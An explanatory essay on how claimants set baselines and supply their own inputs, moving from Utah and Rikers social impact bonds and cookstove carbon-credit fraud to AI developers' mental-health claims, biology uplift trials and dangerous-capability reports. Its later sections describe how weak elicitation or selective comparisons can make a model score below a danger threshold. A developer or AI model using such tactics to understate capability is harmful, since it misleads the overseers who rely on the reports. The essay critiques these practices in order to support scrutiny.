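In 2013 the charity United Way of Salt Lake arranged for Goldman Sachs and J.B. Pritzker, a wealthy backer of early education, to pay for preschool places for poor families in and around Salt Lake City. The investors put in $7 million over five yearly intakes. They were to be repaid from savings on special education, the extra help schools give children with disabilities or learning difficulties.

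Williamson (2015) reported that 595 children attended in the first intake, and that a vocabulary test had flagged 110 of them as likely to need special education. Only one of those 110 used it in kindergarten. The parties counted the other 109 as successes, valued the saving at $2,607 a child, and paid the investors 95% of the total. Most reports put Goldman's payment at $260,000. This was the first success payment to investors under any American contract of this kind.

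Within weeks, nine specialists in early education had reviewed the programme for the *New York Times* and objected. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Researchers Question Success of Utah Social-Impact Bond* (2015), they pointed out that most preschool programmes cut the need for special education by 10% to 20%, and the best, which spend more per child, by about 50%. Utah's backers claimed 99% because they assumed that every flagged child would have needed special education without the preschool. Clive Belfield, an economist who studies early education, concluded that Goldman had either "performed a miracle" or paid for children who were never heading for special education.

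There were good reasons to doubt the flag. It picked out children who scored at least two standard deviations below the national average, which about 3% of children do. According to passages of the *Times* article reproduced on the blog Liberty Blitzkrieg, 30% to 40% of the district's preschoolers had scored that low between 2006 and 2009, and almost none went on to need special education. Between 30% and 50% of the children came from homes where English was not the only language, yet they took the test in English. A child who needs English lessons can fail such a test without having a learning difficulty.

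The table below recalculates the first year's result with invented baselines, to illustrate the formula. The payments assume the same rate per child as the $260,000 payment.

| Invented baseline: share of the 110 who would have needed special education without preschool | Expected cases | Observed cases | Cases avoided | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 110 | 1 | 109 | $260,000 |
| 50% | 55 | 1 | 54 | $129,000 |
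| 20% | 22 | 1 | 21 | $50,000 |

Even the 20% row is generous, since a fall from 22 cases to one is a 95% reduction, nearly twice what the specialists thought the best programmes achieve. If preschool at most halves the need for special education, as the specialists thought, and one flagged child needed it, then about two would have needed it without the preschool. The programme would have spared one child, and the payment would have been about $2,400. That estimate is rough, because a count of one depends heavily on chance and kindergarten is too early to detect many difficulties, but it is far below 109.

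### The backers' reply

The programme's supporters responded at once. Bill Crim, the president of United Way of Salt Lake, cited an earlier study of 737 children from the same district's preschools. The test had flagged 238 of them, and only 11 of those had used special education by the end of third grade. He also complained that the *Times* had compared Utah's low-income children with children of all incomes. Rob Dugger, an investor and campaigner for early education, cited a Pennsylvania programme with a reduction of almost 90%. He added that only the evaluator knew which children the test had flagged, so schools could not have kept them out of special education to please the bank.

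Dugger's point about secrecy is a good one, but secrecy protects only the count of children in special education. It doesn't show how many would have been there without the preschool. Crim's study has the same gap as the bond, because all 238 flagged children had been to preschool. Their low rate of special education could mean that the preschool worked very well or that the test flagged the wrong children. To tell which, the researchers needed flagged children who had not been to preschool.

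*Investing in Our Future*, a later account by Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra, who worked on the project, explains why they had none. Utah could not identify which children had never been to preschool, and it had no statewide test of readiness for kindergarten. The account also describes the backers' assumption that 95% of flagged children would be at risk of failing at school and of being referred for assessment. The investors were paid as if a referral were the same as a place in special education, although it is far short of one.

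The best later evidence, from the same account, is that more of the flagged children entered special education over the following years. Up to second grade their rate was still below that of low-income pupils across Utah, and from third to sixth grade it was about the same. Preschool may have brought a group with serious difficulties down to the average rate, or the group may have been fairly average to begin with. Dubno and colleagues favour the first reading and cite a study in which 74% of children with similarly low language scores were in special education by second to fourth grade. But 34% of the children who scored above the cut-off in that study were too, which suggests the study was done somewhere that uses special education far more than Utah does. Dubno and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

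The best defence of the bond relies little on measurement. Some 2,700 children attended preschool over five years, few of whom would otherwise have had a place, and the state later began to fund preschool itself. Dubno and colleagues call the financial model a tool for getting those places. *A Social Impact Bond without the Impact?*, from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, similarly argues that a rough measure can be good enough to calculate payments, provided nobody exaggerates its precision. It also notes that a cap limited the investors' return to five percentage points above the local government borrowing rate.

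CGD's own numbers are less reassuring than its conclusion. It reports that experts expected about a third of the flagged children to need special education at some point, and that the investors would lose money only if more than half did. On those figures, the investors would have made a profit even if the preschool had no effect. Supporters say these bonds move the risk of failure from taxpayers to investors, but a baseline set that high removes most of the investors' risk. The second and third intakes reached their caps, of 7.26% and 7.19%, before the children had finished sixth grade.

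### The Rikers Island bond

Goldman's earlier bond, at New York City's Rikers Island jail, paid for group therapy meant to improve the decision-making of inmates aged 16 to 18. Almost half of the teenagers who left Rikers came back within a year. Under the contract, the city would pay nothing unless the days they spent back in jail during the year after release fell by at least 10%.

The evaluators, from the Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation, wanted a randomised trial but gave it up after a pilot. They had assigned teenagers at random to housing units with or without the therapy, but staff moved about 40% of them to other units for reasons of security and space, which mixed the two groups (Parsons, Weiss and Wei, 2016, *Impact Evaluation of the Adolescent Behavioral Learning Experience (ABLE) Program*).

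Instead they estimated the baseline in two steps. First, they compared the teenagers of 2013 with teenagers who had passed through Rikers between 2006 and 2010, before the programme existed, and matched the two groups on 34 characteristics such as charge and criminal record. The city itself might also have changed between the two periods, for instance through different policing, so they then followed 19-year-olds, who were too old for the therapy but whose rates of return to jail had historically risen and fallen with those of the younger inmates.

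Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the earlier teenagers spent an average of 50 days back in jail and the 2013 group spent 44. That 12% fall would be enough to pass the target. But if the average for the 19-year-olds also fell from 50 days to 44, we would expect the 2013 group to average 44 days even without the therapy, so the effect is zero. Parsons and colleagues found much the same pattern in the real data. The therapy reached 87% of the eligible teenagers, but their rates of return to jail moved with those of the 19-year-olds, and the programme had no detectable effect.

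The early finding came in 2015, and Goldman used an option in the contract to stop a year early. Anderson and Phillips (2015) report in *What We Learned From the Nation's First Social Impact Bond* that Goldman invested $7.2 million and lost only $1.2 million, because Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the city's former mayor, had guaranteed the other $6 million. Anderson worked for Bloomberg Philanthropies and Phillips for Goldman, and they called the bond a success as a way of paying for services, since taxpayers had paid nothing for a programme that failed. That view is convenient for them, but the evaluation supports it.

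Both contracts had the same lead investor, a measure of success that the parties had agreed beforehand, and an evaluator from outside the bank. They differed in how they set the baseline. The Rikers evaluators had to estimate what would have happened without the programme, using people who had not been through it. The Utah parties had assumed that figure in advance, so their evaluator, who had also helped to design the financial model, only had to count children in special education. If the Rikers parties had also assumed that every teenager would return to jail, the half who would have stayed out anyway would have counted as successes, and Goldman would have made money on a therapy that had no effect.

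The lack of a randomised trial does not excuse Utah either, since Rikers had none. Utah's shortage of records is a better excuse, but it is a reason to claim less. Utah could have said truthfully, and without a baseline, that 109 of 110 children with low vocabulary scores were not in special education a year later.

### Improvement over the last model

AI developers rarely say what would have happened without a model, which is what evaluators mean by "baseline". They more often compare the model with its predecessor, which in effect uses the GIIN's sense of the word, the level at the start.

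OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) is a prominent and fairly detailed example. It announced that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% in conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI supported the claim with three kinds of measurement.

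| Subject of conversation | Real use: fall in unsatisfactory responses since the August version of GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings: fall compared with GPT-4o, an older model | Automated test: share of satisfactory responses, August version to October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional dependence | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

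OpenAI counted a response as bad if it did not fully comply with detailed guides the company had written to the behaviour it wanted. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides. Over 170 clinicians helped with the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists among them rated more than 1,800 responses. Pairs of raters agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. That is respectable for such a difficult judgement, but a different panel could reach a different figure.

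AI models graded the automated test, and there is some reason to doubt such graders. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which proposes a safety test for mental health chatbots, compared its own AI judge with clinicians on the same conversations. The judge gave the top rating 88% of the time and the clinicians 46%. OpenAI's graders may be better, but the table also shows smaller improvements in the clinicians' ratings than in the automated test. The comparison between OpenAI's two sets of results is imperfect because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o.

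The choice of test cases can distort a comparison between models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests on mental health and emotional dependence around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it measures progress poorly. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 conversations, with no overlap. If a tester runs both on only the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%, although they are equally safe. Testing them on the new model's failures would reverse the scores.

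The addendum also gives scores on two self-harm tests that OpenAI had used before. The share of acceptable responses rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on one and from 80.5% to 89.0% on the other, so failures fell by a little under half on both. On the new mental health test, failures fell by 90%. The update was probably a real improvement, but the older tests and the clinicians both suggest that the drop in failures was closer to half than to the headline figure. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests are not typical of ordinary use.

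The 65% to 80% reduction comes from real use, which is the right place to look, but only OpenAI can see those conversations. OpenAI also published no starting rate, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. A family deciding whether to let a troubled teenager use ChatGPT would want to know which.

Outside tests support part of the claim. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how models respond to people in crisis, found a small version of GPT-5 significantly safer than a small version of GPT-4o. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* cites simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations and the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion. But *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that later versions did worse than GPT-5. On its questions about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5 gave harmful responses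 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. The three models ranked in the same order on eating disorders and substance abuse.

The paper's authors have an interest in Ash, a rival chatbot that did best in their comparison, so its lead deserves some suspicion. They have a less obvious reason to make GPT-5 look better than its successors. None of these studies tested the October update against the August version, so the only evidence for the size of the improvement is still OpenAI's own claim.

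OpenAI's next claim of this kind gave readers less information. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long, difficult conversations "improved by 50%" for suicide or self-harm risks and by 16% for risks of harm to others. It gives no starting rates. If the model had responded safely 40% of the time, a 50% improvement might mean a relative increase to 60%, with most of the failures remaining, or an increase of 50 percentage points to 90%.

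Even with better testing, a developer that compares a model with its predecessor gets more credit the worse the predecessor was. GPT-4o was known for flattering its users, and a company that repairs a flawed model it released can report a larger improvement than one that released a sound model to begin with. To learn whether a chatbot leaves people in distress better off, researchers would have to compare those who use it with similar people who call a helpline, talk to a friend or do neither.

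### Uplift trials

Researchers have made that kind of comparison to measure how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. In an uplift trial, they randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task and internet access, but let only one group use AI models. Because the assignment is random, the group without AI provides an estimate of how the other group would have done without it. This is the closest thing in AI safety to the controlled trial that the Rikers evaluators wanted.

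The largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory took place over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people with little laboratory experience, of whom 77 were given leading AI models and the internet, and 76 the internet only. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core series of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

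The trial does not establish that AI gives novices no help in the laboratory. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed a true doubling of the success rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI users also tended to get further through the steps. The authors conclude that the models gave a modest benefit at most, which fits the data.

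Low statistical power is a particular danger here because it can favour the developer. A developer wants to report that its model adds little to what people can already do, and a small or sloppy trial is more likely to find no significant difference. A fund manager, who wants to report a large effect, risks missing it with such a study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for such tests, asks developers to state the size of effect a trial could have detected. It also lists other faults that can hide an effect, such as paying volunteers too little to try hard, or failing to stop the control group from using AI at home. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI tools, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

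The kind of task makes a large difference too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written and computer-based work, in groups of 10 and 47. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. AI may be much better at answering questions about laboratory work than at helping a beginner do it. A developer could cite the laboratory result to reassure the public, or the computer-based result to show off its model's knowledge of biology.

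Success in a trial is only a proxy for harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The result also goes out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues tested the models of mid-2025, and several generations have appeared since. A developer that cites the trial as evidence about a model released in late 2026 is using an outdated result, like the stove fund manager who reprints last year's figure.

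The baseline also changes over time, because anyone planning harm today can use other companies' models, including some that are free to download. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, 15% with the models already available, and 17% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 12 percentage points over the internet alone and two points over the existing models. Both figures are correct, but the two-point figure is the better guide to what this one release adds. If every developer measures its model only against the others, however, each can report a negligible uplift while the success rate climbs from 5% to 17% and beyond, and no company's report accounts for the rise. A developer that gives only the smaller figure should therefore publish the larger one beside it.

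## Carbon credits from cookstoves: checking numbers the claimant supplies

A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Airlines, technology companies and others buy credits voluntarily to set against their own emissions. Like the Utah preschool result, a cookstove credit depends on a baseline, here the wood a household would have burned without the new stove. It also depends on several other quantities, and the company that earns the credits supplies most of them.

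### From a stove to a credit

The stove company installs the stoves, surveys some of the households and sends its figures to an outside verifier. It then applies to a registry, an organisation that sets the rules and issues the credits. In simplified form, the calculation is:

credits = stoves installed × share in use × wood saved per stove × share of wood not regrown × emissions per tonne of wood

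The fourth term accounts for trees growing back. New growth absorbs the carbon dioxide from the wood it replaces, so only the share of harvested wood that exceeds regrowth adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. Nobody can measure that share directly. Experts estimate it with models, according to *Discredited again*, an investigation by the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth.

The table uses the low and high estimates of wood saved from the plans for a real project in Kisii County, Kenya, published by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body. Under the plans' assumptions, a household burns 10 kg of firewood a day, or 3.65 tonnes a year, and a new stove cuts this by 40% to 60%, saving 1.46 to 2.19 tonnes a year. The table's values for the other terms are invented but plausible.

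| Term | Cautious | Optimistic | Optimistic ÷ cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoves installed | 20,000 | 22,000 | 1.10 |
| Share in use | 70% | 90% | 1.29 |
| Wood saved per stove, tonnes a year | 1.46 | 2.19 | 1.50 |
| Share of wood not regrown | 30% | 45% | 1.50 |
| Tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of wood | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.06 |
| Credits a year | 10,400 | 35,100 | 3.37 |

Each optimistic value is at most 50% higher than the cautious one, but the credits more than triple because the terms are multiplied together. If a reviewer corrected one of the two largest overstatements, the company would still have more than twice the cautious total.

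### Over-crediting without fraud

Over-crediting means issuing more credits than the tonnes of emissions avoided. In *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (2024), Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya of the University of California, Berkeley, compared the credits that projects had received under five sets of rules, known as methodologies, with their own estimates of the emissions avoided. Down To Earth reports that the sampled projects had received 9.2 times as many credits as they should have.

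The methodologies differ most in how a company finds out whether people use the stoves. The Berkeley Carbon Trading Project, the researchers' group, sorts them into three types in a submission to the UN. AMS-I-E, AMS-II-G and GS-Simplified rely on short surveys. GS-TPDDTEC requires the company to measure the fuel a sample of households burns over several days, and applies the result to every household that says it uses the stove. GS-Metered tracks stove and fuel use in all the households, through meters or fuel sales records.

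The surveys can be very lenient. Under AMS-II-G, a surveyor may ask only whether the household used the stove in the last week or month, and a yes counts as full use for the whole period. A family that boils water for tea on the new stove and cooks everything else on the old fire earns the company as many credits as one that has stopped using the fire. The Berkeley researchers found that firewood projects under AMS-II-G were the most over-credited. GS-Metered was the most accurate method, but its projects still received 1.5 times as many credits as they should have. Meters don't measure how fast a forest regrows, which may account for some of the remaining excess.

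Much of the over-crediting came from the share of wood not regrown. Companies used old or default values for it although newer ones had existed for eight years, and this alone produced 2.3-fold over-crediting. Dividing the overall factor of 9.2 by 2.3 leaves a factor of four for everything else. As a rough guide, the other four terms would produce that factor if each were about 41% too high.

None of this required fraud, because the rules let a company count a yes as full use and choose an old default. Kammen told the magazine that many methodologies are "more convenient for the companies than they are accurate". On the scale of culpability, a company that believes the default is making an honest error. One that has seen the newer value but uses the old one because it pays better is closer to selective reporting, though its credits look the same.

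A stove company could fairly answer that it followed the rules it was given, and that the Berkeley figures are estimates too. The second point has some force, because errors can also compound in a critic's estimate. If the researchers were too pessimistic by 10% on each of the five terms, their estimate of the emissions avoided would be about 41% too low, and the true over-crediting would be 5.4-fold instead of 9.2-fold. Even then, more than four credits in five would represent emissions that were never avoided. A company could also point out that a stove may spare a family smoke and hours of gathering wood. That is a good reason to pay for stoves, but a buyer who uses a credit to cancel a tonne of emissions needs a tonne to have been avoided.

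Down To Earth and the Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in Delhi, visited two Indian projects in 2023, and their findings suggest how such errors arise. Both companies had assumed that every stove was in use, but the visitors found irregular use. The companies had also treated households as dependent on wood when many had bottled gas and cooked with it. The second error affects the baseline, since a family that already cooks on gas has less wood to save.

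Buyers have done little to discourage this. The magazine cites a 2024 study of 20 companies among the heaviest users of voluntary credits of all kinds. It found that the companies preferred cheap credits, and that 87% of their credits carried a high risk of not representing a real or additional reduction.

### How C-Quest altered its data

C-Quest, a company in Washington, D.C., whose legal name was CQC Impact Investors LLC, was one of the world's largest sellers of carbon credits from cookstoves. In October 2024 it admitted to fraud in settlements with two American regulators. One was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares. Its order, *In the Matter of CQC Impact Investors LLC* (2024), gives the more detailed account and describes three ways in which former senior staff falsified the inputs to the formula.

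The first was to alter surveys of how much fuel households burned. C-Quest had helped to create the methodology it used, according to *In the Matter of CQC Impact Investors LLC* (2024), the parallel order from the CFTC, which regulates commodity markets. The company earned more credits if the new stoves burned more wood, because the methodology estimated the old fire's consumption from the new stove's. Suppose a stove is 2.5 times as efficient as the fire it replaces. A household that burns 2 kg a day on the stove would have burned 5 kg on the fire, so it saves 3 kg. A household that burns 3 kg would have burned 7.5 kg, and so appears to save 4.5 kg.

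Down To Earth reports that, for one project in Malawi, American investigators found executives had raised the surveyed figure from 2.35 kg per stove per day to 3.66 kg. With the other terms unchanged, this yields 56% more credits. Neither number would look odd to an outsider, since some households do burn 3.66 kg a day.

Prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York allege in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* that surveys of four projects in Malawi and Zambia in August 2021 showed only about half the savings C-Quest had expected. Kenneth Newcombe, the company's founder and chief executive, allegedly wrote "This is a disaster for us". He and two colleagues then allegedly agreed to change the results and found someone outside the company to fill in survey forms to match.

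The second method concerned efficiency, the share of the fuel's heat that reaches the pot. A stove had to reach 25% to qualify for credits. In one project, C-Quest's own data showed that the stoves had failed, but the company submitted a figure slightly above 25%. All the credits those stoves received depended on that altered figure.

The third was to report that 100% of the stoves were in operation, when the true rate was typically lower. Sometimes staff checked that a household used its stove before including it in the sample. C-Quest's training materials also told surveyors to visit extra households to make up for those where the stove was missing or broken. If 70% of stoves work, a surveyor following that instruction visits about 143 households to find 100 working stoves, then can report that all 100 in the sample work.

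The CFTC's civil complaint, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Kenneth Newcombe* (2024), alleges that staff also rebuilt broken or missing stoves and reported them as having worked throughout. Only a few repairs were needed because C-Quest surveyed a small number of households and applied the results to all of them. If a company surveys 100 households out of 20,000, each one represents 200, so repairing one stove lets the company claim credits for 200. The complaint also alleges that in 2022, after another disappointing survey, Newcombe named a target number of credits per household, an employee replied that reaching it would mean altering the data, and staff then did so.

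### Credits, shares and cancellations

C-Quest concluded that about six million of its credits, or about 30% of those it had received, should never have been issued. The false data also helped the company sell its shares, because its past credits were the main evidence for its future income. In early 2023 it sold $250 million of shares to a private equity manager acting for two of the manager's funds. The manager had paid $170 million by the time the fraud was discovered. It withheld the rest and later wrote down its stake by about $100 million.

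The registry was Verra, the largest in the voluntary market, and Newcombe had sat on its board. After reviewing 22 of C-Quest's projects, with four left to review, Verra cancelled 5,004,915 credits. Two projects in Malawi accounted for two-thirds of them. The larger had claimed 4,444,642 tonnes, which Verra cut to 2,409,500. At the other extreme, Verra cancelled only 638 of the 49,437 credits that a project in Mozambique had received.

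Verra had issued about 15.8 million credits to the 22 projects. By its own count, the correct number was about 10.8 million, so C-Quest had received 46% too many. That is far less than the 9.2-fold excess in the Berkeley sample, but the two figures measure different things. Verra appears to have corrected the data while keeping its rules, whereas the Berkeley researchers questioned the rules themselves, and C-Quest's methodology was not one of the five they studied. Still, the comparison suggests that lenient rules can inflate credits more than falsified data can, so an investor who checks only whether a company has lied would miss the larger problem.

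### Why the verifiers missed it and the staff did not

C-Quest's operations staff oversaw data collection in the field, and its accounting team sent the data to the verifiers. By then the data no longer included the households with unfavorable results. A verifier who repeated the whole calculation would have found no mistake, because the inputs were false. Visiting the surveyed homes might not have helped either, since a rebuilt stove would have been working on the day of the visit. To find the true rate, a verifier would have had to choose households at random from the full list of installations and arrive before the company's repairmen. C-Quest also hired and paid its verifiers, which gave them little reason to look for problems.

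The investors did no better, because the presentations, projections and questionnaire answers they received from C-Quest all drew on the same altered data. Agreement among these documents therefore did little to confirm the numbers.

Employees knew what had happened in the field, and several raised concerns about discrepancies in mid-2023, a few months after the share sale. The concerns reached the board in December, and the company then began an internal investigation. Newcombe resigned in early 2024, according to Channel 4 (2024). In June, new managers announced they had found wrongdoing and reported it to the authorities and to Verra. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, largely because it had come forward and cooperated.

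The case against the individuals is less settled. Jason Steele, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty. Newcombe and Tridip Goswami, who ran the accounting team, deny wrongdoing. In Carbon Pulse's *Former CQC boss Newcombe denies wrongdoing allegations* (2024), Newcombe blames the accusations on a large investor that, he says, was scheming to take over C-Quest. In December 2024 a judge postponed the trial while Newcombe had cancer treatment. The most recent report of a date, Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health* (2025), puts the next hearing in 2026. The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* lists no verdict, but it also omits the postponements, so it may be out of date.

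### Signs of a flattering input

Outsiders rarely have an employee's knowledge, but some of C-Quest's figures would have justified a question before anyone came forward.

A single stove that scores 25.4% against a 25% threshold proves little, because an honest engineer will design for slightly more than the minimum. Many results just above the threshold and almost none just below it are much more suspicious, and anyone with a list of a company's projects can look for that pattern. AI developers usually want results below the threshold. If a score of 50% on a test of weapons knowledge would oblige a developer to add safeguards, a reported 48% is a reason to ask how hard the testers tried to draw out what the model knows, since slightly less effort could account for the difference.

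Perfect rates are suspicious because random samples rarely produce them, even when most stoves work. If 95% of stoves work, which would be excellent for a village project, the chance that all 100 stoves in a random sample work is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about one in 170. One such result might be luck, but a company that reports 100% in project after project probably isn't sampling at random. An AI model that refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test raises a similar doubt, although in that case the requests were most likely too easy to recognise.

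When the claimant picks the sample, a reviewer needs to know how many households the surveyors approached, as well as how many appear in the results. C-Quest's 100% figure would have looked very different beside a record of the homes its surveyors visited but left out. Similarly, a reviewer checking an AI developer's claims needs to know how many test requests its staff wrote, how many they dropped before publishing, and why.

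Honest mistakes should fall in both directions, so a company that guesses high on usage will sometimes guess low on fuel. If every doubtful choice favours the claimant, carelessness becomes a less convincing explanation. Readers can measure how much those choices matter without private data by putting a cautious value for each term into the company's own formula. For the company with 22,000 stoves, this would reduce the credits from 35,100 to 10,400.

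## Model reports: checking whether the tests support the conclusion

AI developers supply most of the inputs to their own safety figures, as C-Quest did for its carbon credits. But developers often gain from a low result rather than a high one, because a score below a danger threshold can spare them extra safeguards or a delay. A low score may mean that the model is harmless, or that the testers did not try very hard to find out what it can do.

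### A model report as an argument

A reader can divide the case for a model's safety into five parts: the claim, the test, the result, the threshold, and the inference from the result to "safe enough". Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot break into a company's network without expert help. The test is a set of 20 practice networks, and the result is that the model breaks into three of them. The threshold, which the developer chose beforehand, is ten. The inference is that the model is safe enough to release because it broke into fewer than ten networks.

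That step assumes that any model able to attack a real company would break into at least ten of the practice networks, which is false if real networks are easier to enter than the practice ones. It also assumes that three is the most this model can break into, which the test can't establish if the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools.

A score of 12 would leave open whether the model is dangerous, so the developer would need some other argument before calling it safe.

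### How effort changes the score

Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 10% of its attempts. Testers who allow it one attempt will record a failure nine times out of ten. If they allow ten independent attempts and count the task as solved when any of them works, the probability of recording a success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The ten-attempt test is the better guide to what a patient attacker could get from the model, while the one-attempt test is the better guide to how far a customer could rely on it.

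Elicitation involves more than the number of attempts. A model may also fail because it lacks a tool that any real user would give it, gives up early, or puts a correct answer in the wrong format. Testers can fix such problems if they look for them, but they have more reason to look when a result is unwelcome. A stove company whose survey finds few stoves in use loses money, so it will check whether the surveyors went to the wrong village. A developer whose model fails a hacking test has the result it hoped for, so it may stop checking there even if everyone involved is honest.

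The same developer wants high scores on the tests it advertises to customers, such as programming tests. Readers can therefore compare how it ran those tests with how it ran the hacking tests. If the model had many attempts and good tools on the programming tests but one attempt and no tools on the hacking tests, the hacking scores are probably too low.

### Stein-Perlman's review of the 2025 reports

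In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do for safety, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He looked at how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had tested their models for dangerous abilities. His main complaint, which concerns the last of the five steps, is that the companies usually did not explain why their results meant the models were safe, even though the models often seemed to do well on the tests.

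OpenAI's report on its model o3 is his clearest example. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have crossed its threshold for high risk. On three of the four reported tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, o3 matched or beat human experts. On the fourth, it did so well that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, meaning that scores were too near the top to show much more. OpenAI concluded that o3 still fell short of the threshold, but did not explain how it reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it. The conclusion may have been correct, but the published scores were evidence against it.

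Anthropic gave no scores for Claude Opus 4 on three practice networks, reporting only that it had generally done better than an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed on two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous hacking abilities.

Stein-Perlman's other complaint is weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure, but gave no details. Stein-Perlman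 assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but allows that there may have been a good reason.

Google DeepMind's only test of AI research gave the model one attempt at each task, and the company first reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The company deserves some credit for publishing the second figure, which made its model look more capable and so less safe.

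When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. According to Stein-Perlman, the model still had no dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was true even though its tests could not support it. Critics of a weak argument can easily make the mistake of assuming that its conclusion is false.

Stein-Perlman calls his examples of weak elicitation cherry-picked, since the companies had published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that the problem occurred, but not how common it was. His review includes no replies from the companies, which could fairly say that they had reasons they did not publish and that some details of biological tests would help an attacker. The risk of helping an attacker would justify keeping the test questions secret, but it is a weaker excuse for not saying what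 score would have changed the company's conclusion.

### What the reports leave out

Two studies from 2025 checked for omissions more systematically. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, to assess that spring's reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

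STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, a developer has to describe its human graders or its AI grader, depending on which it used. In most cases two analysts scored each test separately, then all three authors settled the disagreements and invited the companies' safety teams to comment before the scores became final.

The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met five of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22 for another. If each company had copied the best practice of the other two, it could have met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully.

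None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. The most notable omissions were an example question, a full account of the elicitation, and the conditions that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Readers need these to check the test, the result and the threshold.

Reed and colleagues also show that leaving out a comparison can hide how capable a model is. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added human experts' scores for the same six tests, the model beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the rest. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test than the model took, which favours the model, but the overall picture is still very different from a modest improvement over the last Gemini.

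In OpenAI's case, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version that requires a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version that requires every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version did not show. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI did not ignore it.

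All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The companies published their reports before the standard existed, so a low score does not mean that a company broke a rule it had accepted. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published too little to score. STREAM measures only reporting, so a developer could score well by perfectly describing a poor test, much as a fund can publish a polished report about very little impact.

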